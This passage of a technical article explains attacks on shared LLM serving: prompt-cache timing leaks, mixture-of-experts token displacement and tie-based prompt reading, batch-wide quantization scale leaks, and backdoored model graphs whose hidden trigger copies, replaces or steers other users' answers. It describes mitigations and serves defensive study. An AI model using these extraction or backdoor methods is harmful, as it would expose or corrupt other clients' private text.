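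Routing can also stop an attack that is otherwise working. In two further trials with eight candidates per position, the right token stood out at all seven positions tested. But in each trial, the request for one wrong candidate missed the cache, so the researchers could not compare all the candidates and stopped.

Larger vocabularies require far more requests. With 2,048 candidates at each of eight positions, the same method would take 49,184 requests, not counting the repeat without a victim. At 1,000 requests a minute, that is about 49 minutes, and the victim's text would have to stay in the cache throughout. An attacker willing to accept more errors could use fewer requests. *KeyPooling* reports finding no stable commercial setting in which arbitrary text could be extracted.

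### More customers than separate caches

A relay could avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate cache domain, within which the provider shares cached text, but providers offer few of them. Anthropic's direct API allows 100 workspaces per organisation, each with its own cache. Anthropic's models have one domain per organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. A client that wants a second OpenAI organisation has to ask OpenAI for it.

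If a relay has N customers and D domains, and N is larger than D, at least two customers must share a domain however the operator assigns them. A relay with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces can do no better than ten customers in each. That leaves

100 × (10 × 9 / 2) = 4,500

pairs of customers who share a cache, out of 499,500 possible pairs. Any two customers picked at random have only a 0.9% chance of sharing, but every customer shares with nine others.

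An attacker can improve those odds by opening more accounts. If the relay assigns each new account to one of 100 workspaces at random, 69 accounts give an even chance that at least one is placed in the clinic's workspace.

### A namespace for each customer

The remedy in *KeyPooling* is for the relay to attach a separate cache namespace for each customer. Like KVGov's salt, the namespace depends on the customer's identity and a secret K, which here only the relay knows:

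*n* = first 128 bits of HMAC<sub>K</sub>(customer, model, provider, policy version)

where HMAC is a keyed hash. The customer's identity must come from the login, not from a value that the customer supplies. With ten million customers, the chance that any two get the same value is at most about 1.5 × 10<sup>−25</sup>. The namespace must also survive every retry, change of credential and further relay, and the provider must use it for both lookups and writes.

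The researchers tried this with NewAPI and OpenAI, sending the namespace in the existing prompt cache key field. The second customer hit the first customer's cached text in all three trials without the namespace and had no hits in three trials with it. The first customer still hit its own text when the namespace was sent. The researchers considered the field a partial remedy because OpenAI documented it as a way to group requests, not as an access control.

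OpenAI's current documentation goes further and recommends a separate key for each customer, to help prevent customers from probing the cache for each other's text. A relay can create a key for every customer, so the shortage of organisations matters less if it does. But OpenAI describes the feature mainly as separate "cache accounting", which covers reported token counts and bills, and does not promise to hide differences in response time.

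Tinfoil, a smaller provider, combines a secret value with the account's identity to select the cache namespace. By default, its software creates one secret automatically and uses it for everything on a machine, so an application that keeps the default on its server puts all its users in one cache. Tinfoil's *Prompt caching* therefore tells developers of multi-user applications to supply a different secret for each user or group.

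To save money, *KeyPooling* proposes the same compromise as *Governing the KV Cache*. Customers would share the public instructions, and the namespace would apply only from the first private token. The researchers modelled the cost by replaying 5,713 requests from a public collection of conversations, each placed after one of five public agent openings. Compared with sharing everything, this compromise raised the cost by 1.7 to 2.5% and exposed no private tokens to other customers. Separating the whole prompt multiplied the cost by 2.29 to 3.14.

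The model uses typical prices for storing and reading cached text and leaves out the effect on the provider's capacity. The split must also fall at the edge of a cache block so that no shared block contains private tokens. OpenAI's key applies to a whole request, so it cannot produce this split.

Without support from the provider, a relay could insert a customer-specific string into the prompt after the public text, which would make it part of the model's input. In one set of local tasks, two versions of such a string reduced correct answers from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85, although a small trial with a commercial model found no loss caused by the string.

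## Expert routing that lets one client's tokens displace another's

Separate cache namespaces keep clients' stored text apart, but the model still processes requests from different clients in the same batch. If the model is a mixture of experts and its serving software limits how many tokens each expert may process, one client's tokens can fill an expert's capacity and displace another client's.

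### How a router assigns tokens to experts

In each layer of an ordinary language model, every token goes through the same large feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this with several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate, or router, that calculates how much weight each expert should have for each token. For a token with internal representation *z*, the layer computes

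MoE(*z*) = g<sub>1</sub>(*z*)e<sub>1</sub>(*z*) + g<sub>2</sub>(*z*)e<sub>2</sub>(*z*) + … + g<sub>n</sub>(*z*)e<sub>n</sub>(*z*)

where e<sub>i</sub>(*z*) is the output of expert *i*, g<sub>i</sub>(*z*) is its weight and *n* is the number of experts. Top-k routing keeps the *k* largest weights and sets the rest to zero, so the machine can skip the other experts. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. A token therefore needs only 12.9 billion of the model's 46.7 billion parameters.

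The gate rarely spreads tokens evenly. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found that the busiest expert in one open model received more than seven times the average load. Experts often run on different GPUs, and a layer finishes only when its busiest expert does. Some developers therefore set a capacity limit,

B<sub>e</sub> = round(*kCBT* / *n*)

where B<sub>e</sub> is the number of tokens that each expert may process, *B* the number of requests in the batch, *T* the number of tokens in each request, and *C* a slack factor. The average load is *kBT*/*n*, so C = 2 lets an expert take twice the average. Once an expert is full, the software either sends further tokens to another expert or drops them. A dropped token continues to the next layer without that expert's contribution.

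Suppose a batch contains two tokens from the law firm and two from the clinic, in that order. The layer has two experts, each token uses one, and C = 1. The limit is

B<sub>e</sub> = round(1 × 1 × 2 × 2 / 2) = 2.

If the gate gives expert 1 the highest weight for all four tokens, the law firm's two tokens fill expert 1's capacity and the software drops the clinic's two tokens. If the law firm had sent tokens suited to expert 2, expert 1 would have processed the clinic's tokens. The clinic sends the same request in both cases but can get a different answer, so the service fails the noninterference condition for correctness.

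An early position in the batch gives only partial protection. When each token uses two experts, the usual method assigns every token's first choice before any second choice. Even if the clinic's request comes earlier in the batch, the law firm's tokens can fill expert 2 as their first choice before the clinic's tokens are assigned to it as their second.

### Changing the answer to 1+1

Hayes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, demonstrated this attack on Mixtral-8x7B. They first had to add a capacity limit, because the released model has none. The victim's request was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", which is 12 tokens long, and the attacker controlled the other seven requests in a batch of eight. The batch held 96 tokens, and each expert could process at most 38. Each token goes to two of the eight experts, so the average load is 2 × 96 / 8 = 24 tokens per expert, and the slack factor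 is 38 / 24, or about 1.6.

Before the attack, the model's most likely answer was the correct one, "2", with a probability of 25.9%, followed by "1" at about 20%. The attacker started from random text, repeatedly replaced five tokens in each of its requests, and kept a change if it reduced the lead of "2" over the most likely wrong answer. At the start, the second expert processed 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. By the 60th round, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 of that expert's places, the software dropped the victim's token, and "1" became the most likely answer.

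To guide this search, the attacker needs the probabilities for the victim's answer, which an API returns only to the victim. An attacker who knows the victim's prompt could instead prepare the hostile text using its own copy of it. Hostile text may also work on prompts it was not designed for. Hayes and colleagues tried theirs on two other sums, and it changed the answer to one.

The attack worked when each expert could take 20% or 40% of the batch, but failed at 50% and above. It also failed when the victim's request came first. Such settings may still be vulnerable, because the random search ran for only 1,000 rounds. Even at a slack factor of 3.2, an expert has 77 places, fewer than the attacker's 84 tokens.

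Later work suggests that an expert is easier to fill than the random search implied. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that a prompt of one token repeated many times sends nearly all its tokens to the same few experts, and that almost any token in the vocabulary works. An attacker without access to the model can't choose which experts this fills, but can try different tokens.

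### Reading a prompt from a tie

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, turned the competition for places into a way to read the victim's text. They changed Mixtral to use expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the tokens with the highest weights for it from the whole batch. The number it takes is

K = *B* × *L* × γ / *N*

where *B* is the number of requests, *L* the length of the longest one, *N* the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. For 32 requests, a longest request of 40 tokens, γ = 1 and eight experts, each expert takes 160 of the 1,280 positions in the batch.

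Suppose the attacker knows the start of the victim's message and wants to learn the next letter. It sends blocking text that gets high weights from one expert and fills all but one of that expert's places. It also sends a probe containing the known start and a guess at the next letter. The guessed letter and the victim's letter then compete for the last place. The attacker submits the batch twice, first with the probe before the victim's message and then with the probe after it.

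| Weight of the guessed letter | Probe comes first | Victim comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's letter | Expert processes the guess | Expert processes the guess |
| Lower than the victim's letter | Expert drops the guess | Expert drops the guess |
| Equal, because the guess is right | Expert processes the guess | Expert drops the guess |

When the attacker guesses correctly, the guessed letter gets the same weight as the victim's, because the two letters and everything before them are the same. The software breaks this tie by position in the batch, so reordering the batch changes the output for the attacker's own probe. A wrong guess normally gets a different weight, so its position makes no difference. The attacker can therefore check a guess without seeing the victim's answer.

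The tie-breaking rule comes from how PyTorch, the library that ran the model, orders equal entries. On a GPU, the version used in the experiment kept equal entries in their original order when it sorted more than 32 items, but not always when it sorted fewer. The attacker added a long padding request to raise K above 32. On a CPU, the order of equal entries was inconsistent even in longer lists.

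The attacker also has to work out why the probe's output changed, since other experts may have dropped some of the probe's tokens. To do this, the attacker runs a private copy of the model with different combinations of experts switched on and looks for the combination that matches the output. Two layers of eight experts allow 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 combinations for one token. Yona and colleagues checked only the 2,517 that differed from an initial estimate in at most four places. Mixtral's full 32 layers would allow 2<sup>256</sup> combinations.

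The attack fully recovered 996 of the 1,000 most common English words, and 4,833 of their 4,838 letters. It took about 100 queries to the target model per letter, plus many more to the private copy. An attacker who already had a complete candidate message could check it with two queries.

The conditions were much easier than those of a real service. The model consisted of Mixtral's first two layers, and the attacker guessed from 27 characters (the lower-case letters and the space). The researchers rounded the router weights to five decimal places so that matching letters would tie exactly, and they let the attacker set the order of the batch. The same method would need more than 100,000 queries per token if the candidates were all 32,000 tokens in Mixtral's vocabulary. A language model that proposes likely guesses, as in PromptPeek, could reduce that number. Yona and colleagues considered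 the attack infeasible against real systems at the time.

### Getting into the victim's batch

Both experiments placed the attacker's requests in the victim's batch. A client of a real service would first have to reach the right replica. If the provider chooses among *R* replicas at random, the probability that at least one of *m* requests reaches the victim's is

1 − (1 − 1/*R*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

For 50 replicas and 50 requests, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.64. Sending 114 requests raises it to 0.9.

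Getting one request onto the victim's replica gives an attacker much less influence than controlling the batch. The attack on the sum used seven hostile requests alongside the victim's. If an attacker sends 50 requests, the chance that at least seven reach the victim's replica is about 1 in 17,000. Sending 350 would put seven there on average, but they would share the machine with other clients' requests. On a machine working on 700 answers at once, like DeepSeek's in early 2025, those seven would make up 1% of the requests.

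The hostile requests must also be running while the victim's prompt passes through the experts. This happens only during prefill, which may take a single step. After that, each step contains just one new token of the victim's answer.

An attacker who wants to spoil answers at random has an easier task, because one long prompt can contain the same number of tokens as many short ones. Suppose a model like Mixtral processes 2,048 prompt tokens in a step and, with C = 1.6, limits each expert to round(2 × 1.6 × 2,048 / 8) = 819 places. A single prompt that repeats one token could fill two experts in a layer, and any other client's prompt in that step could lose tokens. The attacker would not know whose answer it had changed or how.

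Reading a prompt is far harder because the victim's text must go through prefill again for every query. At 100 queries per letter, recovering a five-letter word requires the victim's message to be in the attacker's batch about 500 times. A real client usually sends a message once. If it sends the same message again, the server may use a prompt cache to skip the prefill, so the victim's tokens would not compete with the attacker's for expert capacity.

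### How current models assign tokens

An attacker also needs a model that drops tokens or uses expert-choice routing, and neither appears to be normal in current open models. He and colleagues (2025) write that existing models often process every token when answering requests, even if they were trained with token dropping, as DeepSeek-V2 was. DeepSeek-V3 handles popular experts by running extra copies of them. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as using top-k routing, where each token's weights determine its experts.

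This evidence describes common practice, not a check of each model's serving code. A provider can also change the routing of a model it hosts, and developers of closed models seldom publish routing details. But neither DeepMind attack works on Mixtral as released, and the papers give no example of a commercial service with the settings the attacks need.

### Delay without dropped tokens

If a model has no capacity limit, an attacker can instead slow it down by overloading a few experts. Huang and colleagues did this with their repeated-token prompts on unaltered open models whose experts ran on several GPUs. The other GPUs had to wait for the overloaded ones before starting the next layer. Mixtral sends each token to two experts, so with one expert on each of eight GPUs, each GPU would normally handle a quarter of the tokens. If every token goes to the same two experts, two GPUs each handle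 all the tokens, four times their normal load.

The measured delays were smaller. When half the requests in a batch were hostile, time to first token on eight GPUs rose by 7 to 65%, depending on the model. When all were hostile, it rose by 20 to 148%, which would delay other clients' requests waiting behind the batch. Spreading experts over more GPUs made the attack stronger. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a half-hostile batch added 12% to this time on eight GPUs and 53% on 32.

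Huang and colleagues also sent long repeated-token prompts to commercial APIs, at a low rate to avoid disrupting them. The first token took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive as it did with normal prompts, depending on the model. This measured only the attacker's own wait, so it doesn't show that anyone else's request slowed down. Other requests did slow down in the local experiments, but an attacker would need to supply half the requests in a batch to get the same result on a busy service.

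### Faster serving makes answers depend on the batch again

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to speed up mixture-of-experts models by choosing experts based on the whole batch. They tested these methods for speed and accuracy on ordinary requests. Some of the methods would bring back the competition that the DeepMind attacks relied on.

He and colleagues propose a capacity limit for serving. They compared dropping tokens by batch position with dropping those with the lowest router weights. At a slack factor of 1.5, dropping by position reduced average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 64.0% to 55.1%, while dropping by weight reduced it to 63.1%. They call the second rule stable because shuffling the batch does not change which tokens it drops. However, one client's tokens can still displace another's by having higher weights. When an expert is too full, this rule selects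 tokens much as expert choice does. He and colleagues apply the limit separately on each device, so an attacker would have to reach the victim's device as well as the victim's replica.

Other methods limit how many experts the machine loads. During decoding, it has to fetch the weights of every expert that any request uses, and this takes most of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. If the choices were random, 16 requests would need

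128 × (1 − (1 − 8/128)<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 82

different experts. Oncescu and colleagues let each token keep only its first few choices. It then fills its remaining places with experts that the machine is already loading for other requests. With three guaranteed experts per token, the expert layers took 39% less time. The model scored 61.2% on a coding test, compared with 62.1% normally and 37.4% when tokens could not borrow experts. Most of the recovered accuracy therefore depends on what other requests are in the batch.

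An attacker's request can change which experts the victim's tokens borrow, but not which ones they are guaranteed. If it makes the machine load an expert that ranks higher for a victim's token, that expert can replace a lower-ranked one the token would otherwise have borrowed. The attacker's request could also reveal something about the victim, because its output depends on which experts other requests caused the machine to load. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) warns that a record of which experts processed each token could let an attacker recover private prompts. An attacker in the batch would get a much vaguer signal, since it could learn only about the combined experts of all the requests. Nobody appears to have tested whether that signal is useful.

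Attacks that observe expert choices more directly need access to the machine, so a client who can only send requests to an API cannot use them. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attacker who removes a page of each expert from memory, waits while the victim generates one token, and times how long each page takes to reload. A fast reload means the victim used that expert. *GATEBLEED* (2025) used a processor's power-saving behaviour to tell which of two experts a small model had used.

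Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, set a fixed number of experts that the machine may load for a whole batch. The software ranks each expert *u* by

D<sub>u</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>t,u</sub><sup>2</sup> ê<sub>u</sub>(*z*<sub>t</sub>)

where the sum runs over the tokens *t* that would normally use the expert, *w*<sub>t,u</sub> is the router weight and ê<sub>u</sub>(*z*<sub>t</sub>) is the predicted squared size of the expert's output. A token whose expert does not make the list uses its next choice among those that do. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with 16 requests in a batch, a budget of 16 experts increased throughput by 60% with almost no loss of average accuracy. A budget of ten increased it by 73%, but average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 76.4%.

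Here hostile requests could displace the victim's experts. If 15 of the 16 requests concentrated on the same eight experts, those experts would probably take eight of the ten places, leaving the victim two others instead of its usual eight. Abbasi and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary benchmark batches, so the loss of accuracy in a hostile batch is unknown. Because their method keeps normal routing during prefill, an attacker could affect the victim's answer only while the model was generating it.

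### Keeping clients' tokens from competing

Removing the capacity limit prevents one client's tokens from displacing another's under top-k routing. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their attack failed on Mixtral without a limit. But popular experts can then delay the whole batch, which attackers exploit with repeated-token prompts.

Increasing the slack makes an expert harder to fill but doesn't rule out displacement until the limit covers the entire batch. That happens at C = *n*/*k*, which is 4 for Mixtral and 16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that point the limit no longer reduces the worst-case load, so the provider might as well remove it.

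Hayes and colleagues also recommend randomizing the order of requests, which made their attack fail. Hostile tokens can still fill an expert before the software reaches some of the other clients' tokens, but the attacker can't choose whose tokens are displaced. Random order may only increase the number of queries the tie attack needs. The result of a correct guess depends on whether the probe or the victim's message comes first, whereas a wrong guess gives the same result in any order. If the attacker can repeat the batch five times, a correct guess will produce both results with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 94%, assuming that no other ties interfere. Randomly changing the routing weights or capacity would be harder to get around, but could make clients' answers less consistent.

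For sensitive requests, the provider could run the model twice with the batch in different orders and investigate any difference between the answers. This doubles the computation and detects an attack without preventing it.

Yona and colleagues recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch. A provider could do this by applying the capacity limit to each request separately. For a 12-token request to Mixtral with C = 1.6, each expert would have round(2 × 1.6 × 12 / 8) = 5 places that no other client's tokens could take. Eight such requests could send at most 40 tokens to one expert, close to the shared limit of 38, so the load would still be bounded. A repeated-token prompt would mostly lose its own tokens. Honest requests that relied heavily on a few experts would also lose more tokens, because they could no longer use places that other requests left empty.

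This works only during prefill. In decoding, each request has one token per step, and the formula gives round(2 × 1.6 × 1 / 8) = 0 places. The software would have to allow each request at least one place, and a request with only one token could never exceed that limit.

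## Quantization scales and altered model graphs that mix requests in a batch

Other requests in a batch can change a client's output even in a model without mixture-of-experts layers. The cause is usually rounding that varies with the number of requests. But some quantization methods make one client's output depend on the content of another's request. Someone who alters a model before a provider deploys it can create a much more direct dependence.

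### Batch size changes the rounding

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A language model adds thousands of products to compute each internal value, and adding them in a different order can change the last few digits.

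*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes a language model's varying answers to changes in batch size. It disputes the common explanation that they vary because the GPU's parallel cores may finish in a different order each time. If the server processes exactly the same batch twice, the model gives exactly the same results. A kernel, the GPU program for one operation such as a matrix multiplication, normally gives each core whole sums to compute. When the batch is too small to keep every core busy, the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. The results for the clinic's request can therefore be rounded slightly differently when it runs alone than when it runs with fifty others.

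A tiny difference can change a token when two candidates are almost equally likely, and the model then continues from the changed text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set to choose the most probable token at every step, but it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

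*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that GPU count and version also change a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the largest source of nondeterminism as varying batch sizes, which occur because the server groups requests from different users.

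Batch-invariant kernels solve this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. Attention is the hardest operation to change, because a long KV cache often makes it worthwhile to split the sum. An ordinary kernel divides the cache evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the GPU busy. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it might always divide 1,000 cached tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

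With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. It took 26 seconds to process 1,000 requests to an eight-billion-parameter model with ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. vLLM now includes a batch-invariant mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is in beta, operators have to switch it on, and it may reduce performance.

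None of these studies recovered any of another client's text from changes in rounding, and Thinking Machines Lab distinguishes the effect from information leaking across the batch. The rounding depends on how much work the batch contains, not on the content of the other requests, so the law firm could learn at most how busy the replica is. The effect still violates the strict condition for correctness, because the law firm can change the wording of the clinic's output by sending more requests, although it cannot choose the new wording.

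The order of additions can also depend on how much of a prompt came from a prompt cache. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 are new, it uses four blocks. A cache hit could therefore change the last digits of the output as well as its speed. This might also explain why OpenAI's embedding model returned slightly different numbers on a cache hit, which Gu and colleagues attributed to lower-precision storage.

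### One scale for the whole batch

Quantization saves time as well as memory. A provider can quantize the weights once, before any client sends a request, but the activations, the numbers the model computes from a client's text, are different for every request. Static quantization fixes their expected range in advance from sample data, while dynamic quantization measures the range as the model runs. Per-tensor dynamic quantization measures one range for the whole array of activations, which contains every request in the batch.

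With 8-bit integers, the software divides the range into 255 steps of size

α = (max − min) / 255

where max and min are the largest and smallest activations in the batch. It then converts each activation *x* to a whole number *q* between 0 and 255:

*q* = round(*x*/α + β), with β = −round(min/α).

The number *q* represents the value α(*q* − β). Since β is a whole number, the rounding error depends only on how close *x*/α is to a whole number.

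Suppose the attacker's activations run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.31. The table compares two victims, one whose activations stay within that range and one whose largest activation is 2.

| | Victim stays within the range | Victim raises the maximum to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the batch | −1 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| α | 2/255 ≈ 0.00784 | 3/255 ≈ 0.01176 |
| 0.31/α | 39.5 | 26.4 |
| Nearest whole number of steps | 40 | 26 |
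| Restored value | 0.314 | 0.306 |

The attacker sends the same text in both cases, but the model continues its calculation with a different number, which can change the attacker's output.

If the victim's activations stay within the attacker's range, they don't affect α, so a single layer may reveal nothing. But each layer has its own range, and the victim's activations may set the maximum in one layer and the minimum in another. Together, these effects form a pattern that depends on the victim's token. The more layers a model has, the less likely two different tokens are to produce the same pattern.

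The law firm's request can also affect the clinic's. If the law firm could raise the maximum to 100, one step would be about 0.4, and the clinic's 0.31 would become 0.396. A client can influence the activations only through its text, so it is unclear how much damage it could do this way.

### Recovering an answer from log probabilities

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) named this leak "Quantamination" in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* and showed how to use it to read text. Their attack works during decoding. With two requests in the batch, each step processes one token from the attacker and one from the victim.

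While the model generates both answers, the attacker records the log probability of the most likely token at each step of its own. Later, on a private copy of the model, the attacker can pair its own first token with a candidate for the victim's first token and compare the resulting log probability with the recorded one. If the two differ by less than one millionth, the attacker accepts the candidate and moves on to the next position. A language model ranks the candidates so that the attacker tries likely ones first.

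The attacker has to share a batch with the victim only once, because the recording contains everything the search uses. PromptPeek, by contrast, needs the victim's text to stay in the cache until the last guess. Rate limits don't slow the private search. For a closed model, the attacker would have to test each candidate through the API, in batches that contain only its own requests. It would also need the model to repeat its earlier answer exactly, which requires the model to choose the most probable token at every step.

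Foerster and colleagues tested three small models on passages of up to 20 tokens and stopped any run that took more than four hours.

| Model | Victim's text | Finished runs, of 100 | Correct tokens in finished runs | Average candidates tried per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories-1M | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
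| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The accuracy of 99.6 to 100% excludes the 196 of 500 runs that reached the time limit. Most of those runs used a model trained on children's stories to guess encyclopedia or news text, which it predicts badly. Foerster and colleagues consider that case unrealistic because the victim's answer would come from the same model the attacker uses for guessing. The time limit also reflects their computing budget, and an attacker could search longer. Trying tokens in random order would take about 25,000 attempts per token.

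Foerster and colleagues also used this method to identify images. They put a victim's handwritten digit in a batch with one of the attacker's and gave the attacker all 10,000 possible images to compare. With carefully chosen images of its own, the attacker identified the victim's exact image in all 30 trials across three classifiers. When the researchers removed the victim's image from the set, the attacker's best guess at the digit was right 10 to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The leak can therefore confirm an exact candidate but reveals little about what an unknown input resembles. Language models are more exposed because their vocabulary is a complete list of candidates for the next token.

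### What the attack assumes about a real service

The largest model in the text experiments had 135 million parameters, far fewer than a typical commercial model. Every private test would take more computation on a larger model, but size alone may not protect a service, because a deeper model gives each token a more distinctive pattern.

The victim's prompt is a more serious obstacle. In the experiments, nothing came before the secret text, but in a real request, the prompt affects the activations of every token in the answer. To recover the clinic's summary, the law firm would apparently have to start its private tests from the clinic's full note, because otherwise they would not match the recording even for the right token.

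The attacker also needs to know what else is in the batch. Foerster and colleagues used a batch of two and suggest that, in a batch of N, the attacker could send N − 1 identical requests. That might be possible on a small server with room for 16 requests. On a machine as busy as DeepSeek's, with 700 answers in progress, the attacker would have to send 699 requests. If the batch includes other clients' requests, their tokens can also set the range, and the attacker would have to guess their text along with the victim's.

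Foerster and colleagues assume that two requests stay in the same batch until one of them finishes, because moving a request would mean reorganising its KV cache. This is plausible for those two requests, but continuous batching can let others join or leave the batch after every step. The attacker's answer must also start no later than the victim's. If it starts ten tokens late, the attacker has no recording of the first ten and cannot reconstruct the text that the later tokens depend on.

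Finally, the attacker must be able to distinguish the signal from ordinary variation in the model's outputs. The attack compares values to within one millionth. Foerster and colleagues sent "Hello my name is" to a Llama model 20 times through OpenRouter, using the setting that should always choose the most probable token, and the log probabilities of the first three output tokens still varied between runs. Differences in hardware, serving software, sampling rules or batch size could explain this. They did not carry out the attack against a commercial service.

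### Which settings share a scale

The leak disappears if the software calculates a separate scale for each token. If the law firm's token has activations from −1 to 1, its scale is then α = 2/255 whatever the clinic sends. Unlike separate prompt caches, per-token scales need not slow the system down. They can even be faster, because a single range for the batch forces the GPU's cores to combine their results before continuing. They are also usually more accurate, because a token with very large activations no longer makes the steps coarser for all the others. Static scales prevent the leak too, because they do not depend on any current request.

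In April 2026, Foerster and colleagues listed four widely used programs that could share a scale across a batch. "Default" in the table means that an operator who turns on this kind of quantization gets a shared scale unless they choose otherwise. It does not mean that the program quantizes activations by default.

| Program | Setting | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | FP8 (8-bit floating-point) conversion when the model loads | Default |
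| SGLang | Per-tensor FP8 through the torchao library | Optional |
| ONNX Runtime | The `quantize_dynamic()` function | Default |
| PyTorch | Its quantization observers | Default |

SGLang and vLLM already used per-token scales for 8-bit integers, so the main risk in language-model serving came from FP8. SGLang also offers a per-row FP8 setting, which gives each token its own scale.

The entry for vLLM is out of date for some common hardware. Older vLLM documentation describes a single activation scale for FP8 conversion. For dynamic quantization, vLLM 0.11.1 uses per-token scales if the GPU supports certain fast FP8 kernels, and a shared scale otherwise. A comment in the source code gives performance, not security, as the reason.

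As of October 2026, vLLM's *Online Quantization* still lists a setting named `fp8_per_tensor`. According to a note there, linear layers use per-token activation scales on some GPUs, including Nvidia's Ada and Hopper generations. A provider that uses this setting on H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, would therefore avoid the leak in those layers. The note does not cover the expert layers of mixture-of-experts models or every other GPU. Version 0.7.3 added per-token FP8 as a separate option on AMD GPUs, according to vLLM's *PTPC-FP8*. Operators can also choose settings that give each group of 32 or 128 activations its own scale. These settings do not mix clients' data because each group lies within one token.

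Batch-invariant kernels would not remove a shared scale, because they fix the order of additions, while the scale depends on a maximum, which is the same in any order. A deterministic mode that kept the shared scale could even help the attacker by removing the variation that hides the signal. A provider that turns on such a mode still has to check how the software calculates its scales.

### Altering a model before deployment

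Quantamination is an accidental result of efficient serving, but Küchler and colleagues study an attacker who deliberately adds a path between requests to the model's graph, the list of operations that turns an input into an output. Once the model is in service, the attacker needs only an ordinary client's access to send the secret trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger.

The alteration has one component that recognises the trigger and another that moves data between positions in the batch. Küchler and colleagues describe three versions:

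- The "get" attack copies the victim's output to the attacker. The victim still receives the correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything.
- The "set" attack replaces the victim's output with the attacker's. The clinic could receive a summary that the law firm had chosen.
- The "steer" attack shifts the model's internal representation of the victim's request so that the answer changes in a direction the attacker prepared in advance.

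The get and set attacks always work once the trigger activates them, because they only move data. They do not expose the victim's prompt, since the alteration acts after the model has processed the prompt. Steering can overcome this limit by making the model repeat the user's question before answering. The attacker would presumably combine steering with the get attack to read the repeated question.

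Steering does not always work, so Küchler and colleagues tested it on three open models. They tried seven choices of layer for each goal and used 100 text samples. The table gives the best result for each model and how often the unaltered models produced the same kind of output.

| Goal | Gemma-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Apertus-8B | Unaltered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's question | 93% | 100% | 99% | 5 to 8% |
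| Refuse to answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 to 29% |
| Threaten to report the user | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0 to 2% |

Some other choices of layer succeeded only 3% of the time. This would not hinder an attacker, who can try every layer in private before releasing the model. The test for refusal was crude, since it treated any answer containing "sorry" as one.

This attack needs much less effort during use than attacks on unaltered models. It requires no guesses, no private copy of the victim's text and no log probabilities, and a single triggered request can return a complete answer. But the attacker does not control which requests the server puts in a batch, so the law firm would usually get a stranger's answer instead of the clinic's. Küchler and colleagues consider untargeted attacks, for example to support phishing, the greater threat.

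The attacker's main difficulty is getting the altered model into service. Küchler and colleagues think that code review at leading AI companies may deter a rogue employee. They see more danger in models that third parties convert to another format or fine-tune and then upload to public collections such as Hugging Face. A hosting firm that downloads such a model may not inspect its graph. In their Gemma example, the get and set attacks together added 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 KB to a 5.7 GB file. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the change because they would not contain the trigger.

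### Tracing each client's data through the graph

Küchler and colleagues also wrote the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that looks for connections between requests without needing to know the trigger. It analyses models in ONNX, an open format that represents a model as a graph of operations. The checker labels each client's input and works out which labels could reach each number in the output. If each client's output carries only that client's label, the graph keeps their data separate.

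Keeping a full list of labels for every number would take too much memory, so the checker stores only the lowest and highest. Suppose the clinic has label 1, the law firm has label 2 and another client has label 3. A number that depends only on the clinic's input has the pair (1, 1). When an operation combines two numbers, the checker combines their pairs by the rule

(*a*, *b*) ⋆ (*c*, *d*) = (min(*a*, *c*), max(*b*, *d*)).

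Model weights belong to no client and have the pair (+∞, −∞), so multiplying the clinic's number by a weight leaves its pair at (1, 1). Adding a number from the client with label 3 gives (1, 3). The two entries differ, so the result depends on more than one client. The pair does not show whether the law firm's data also contributed, but the check does not require that information. Later operations can only lower the first entry or raise the second, so mixed data can never again appear to come from a single client.

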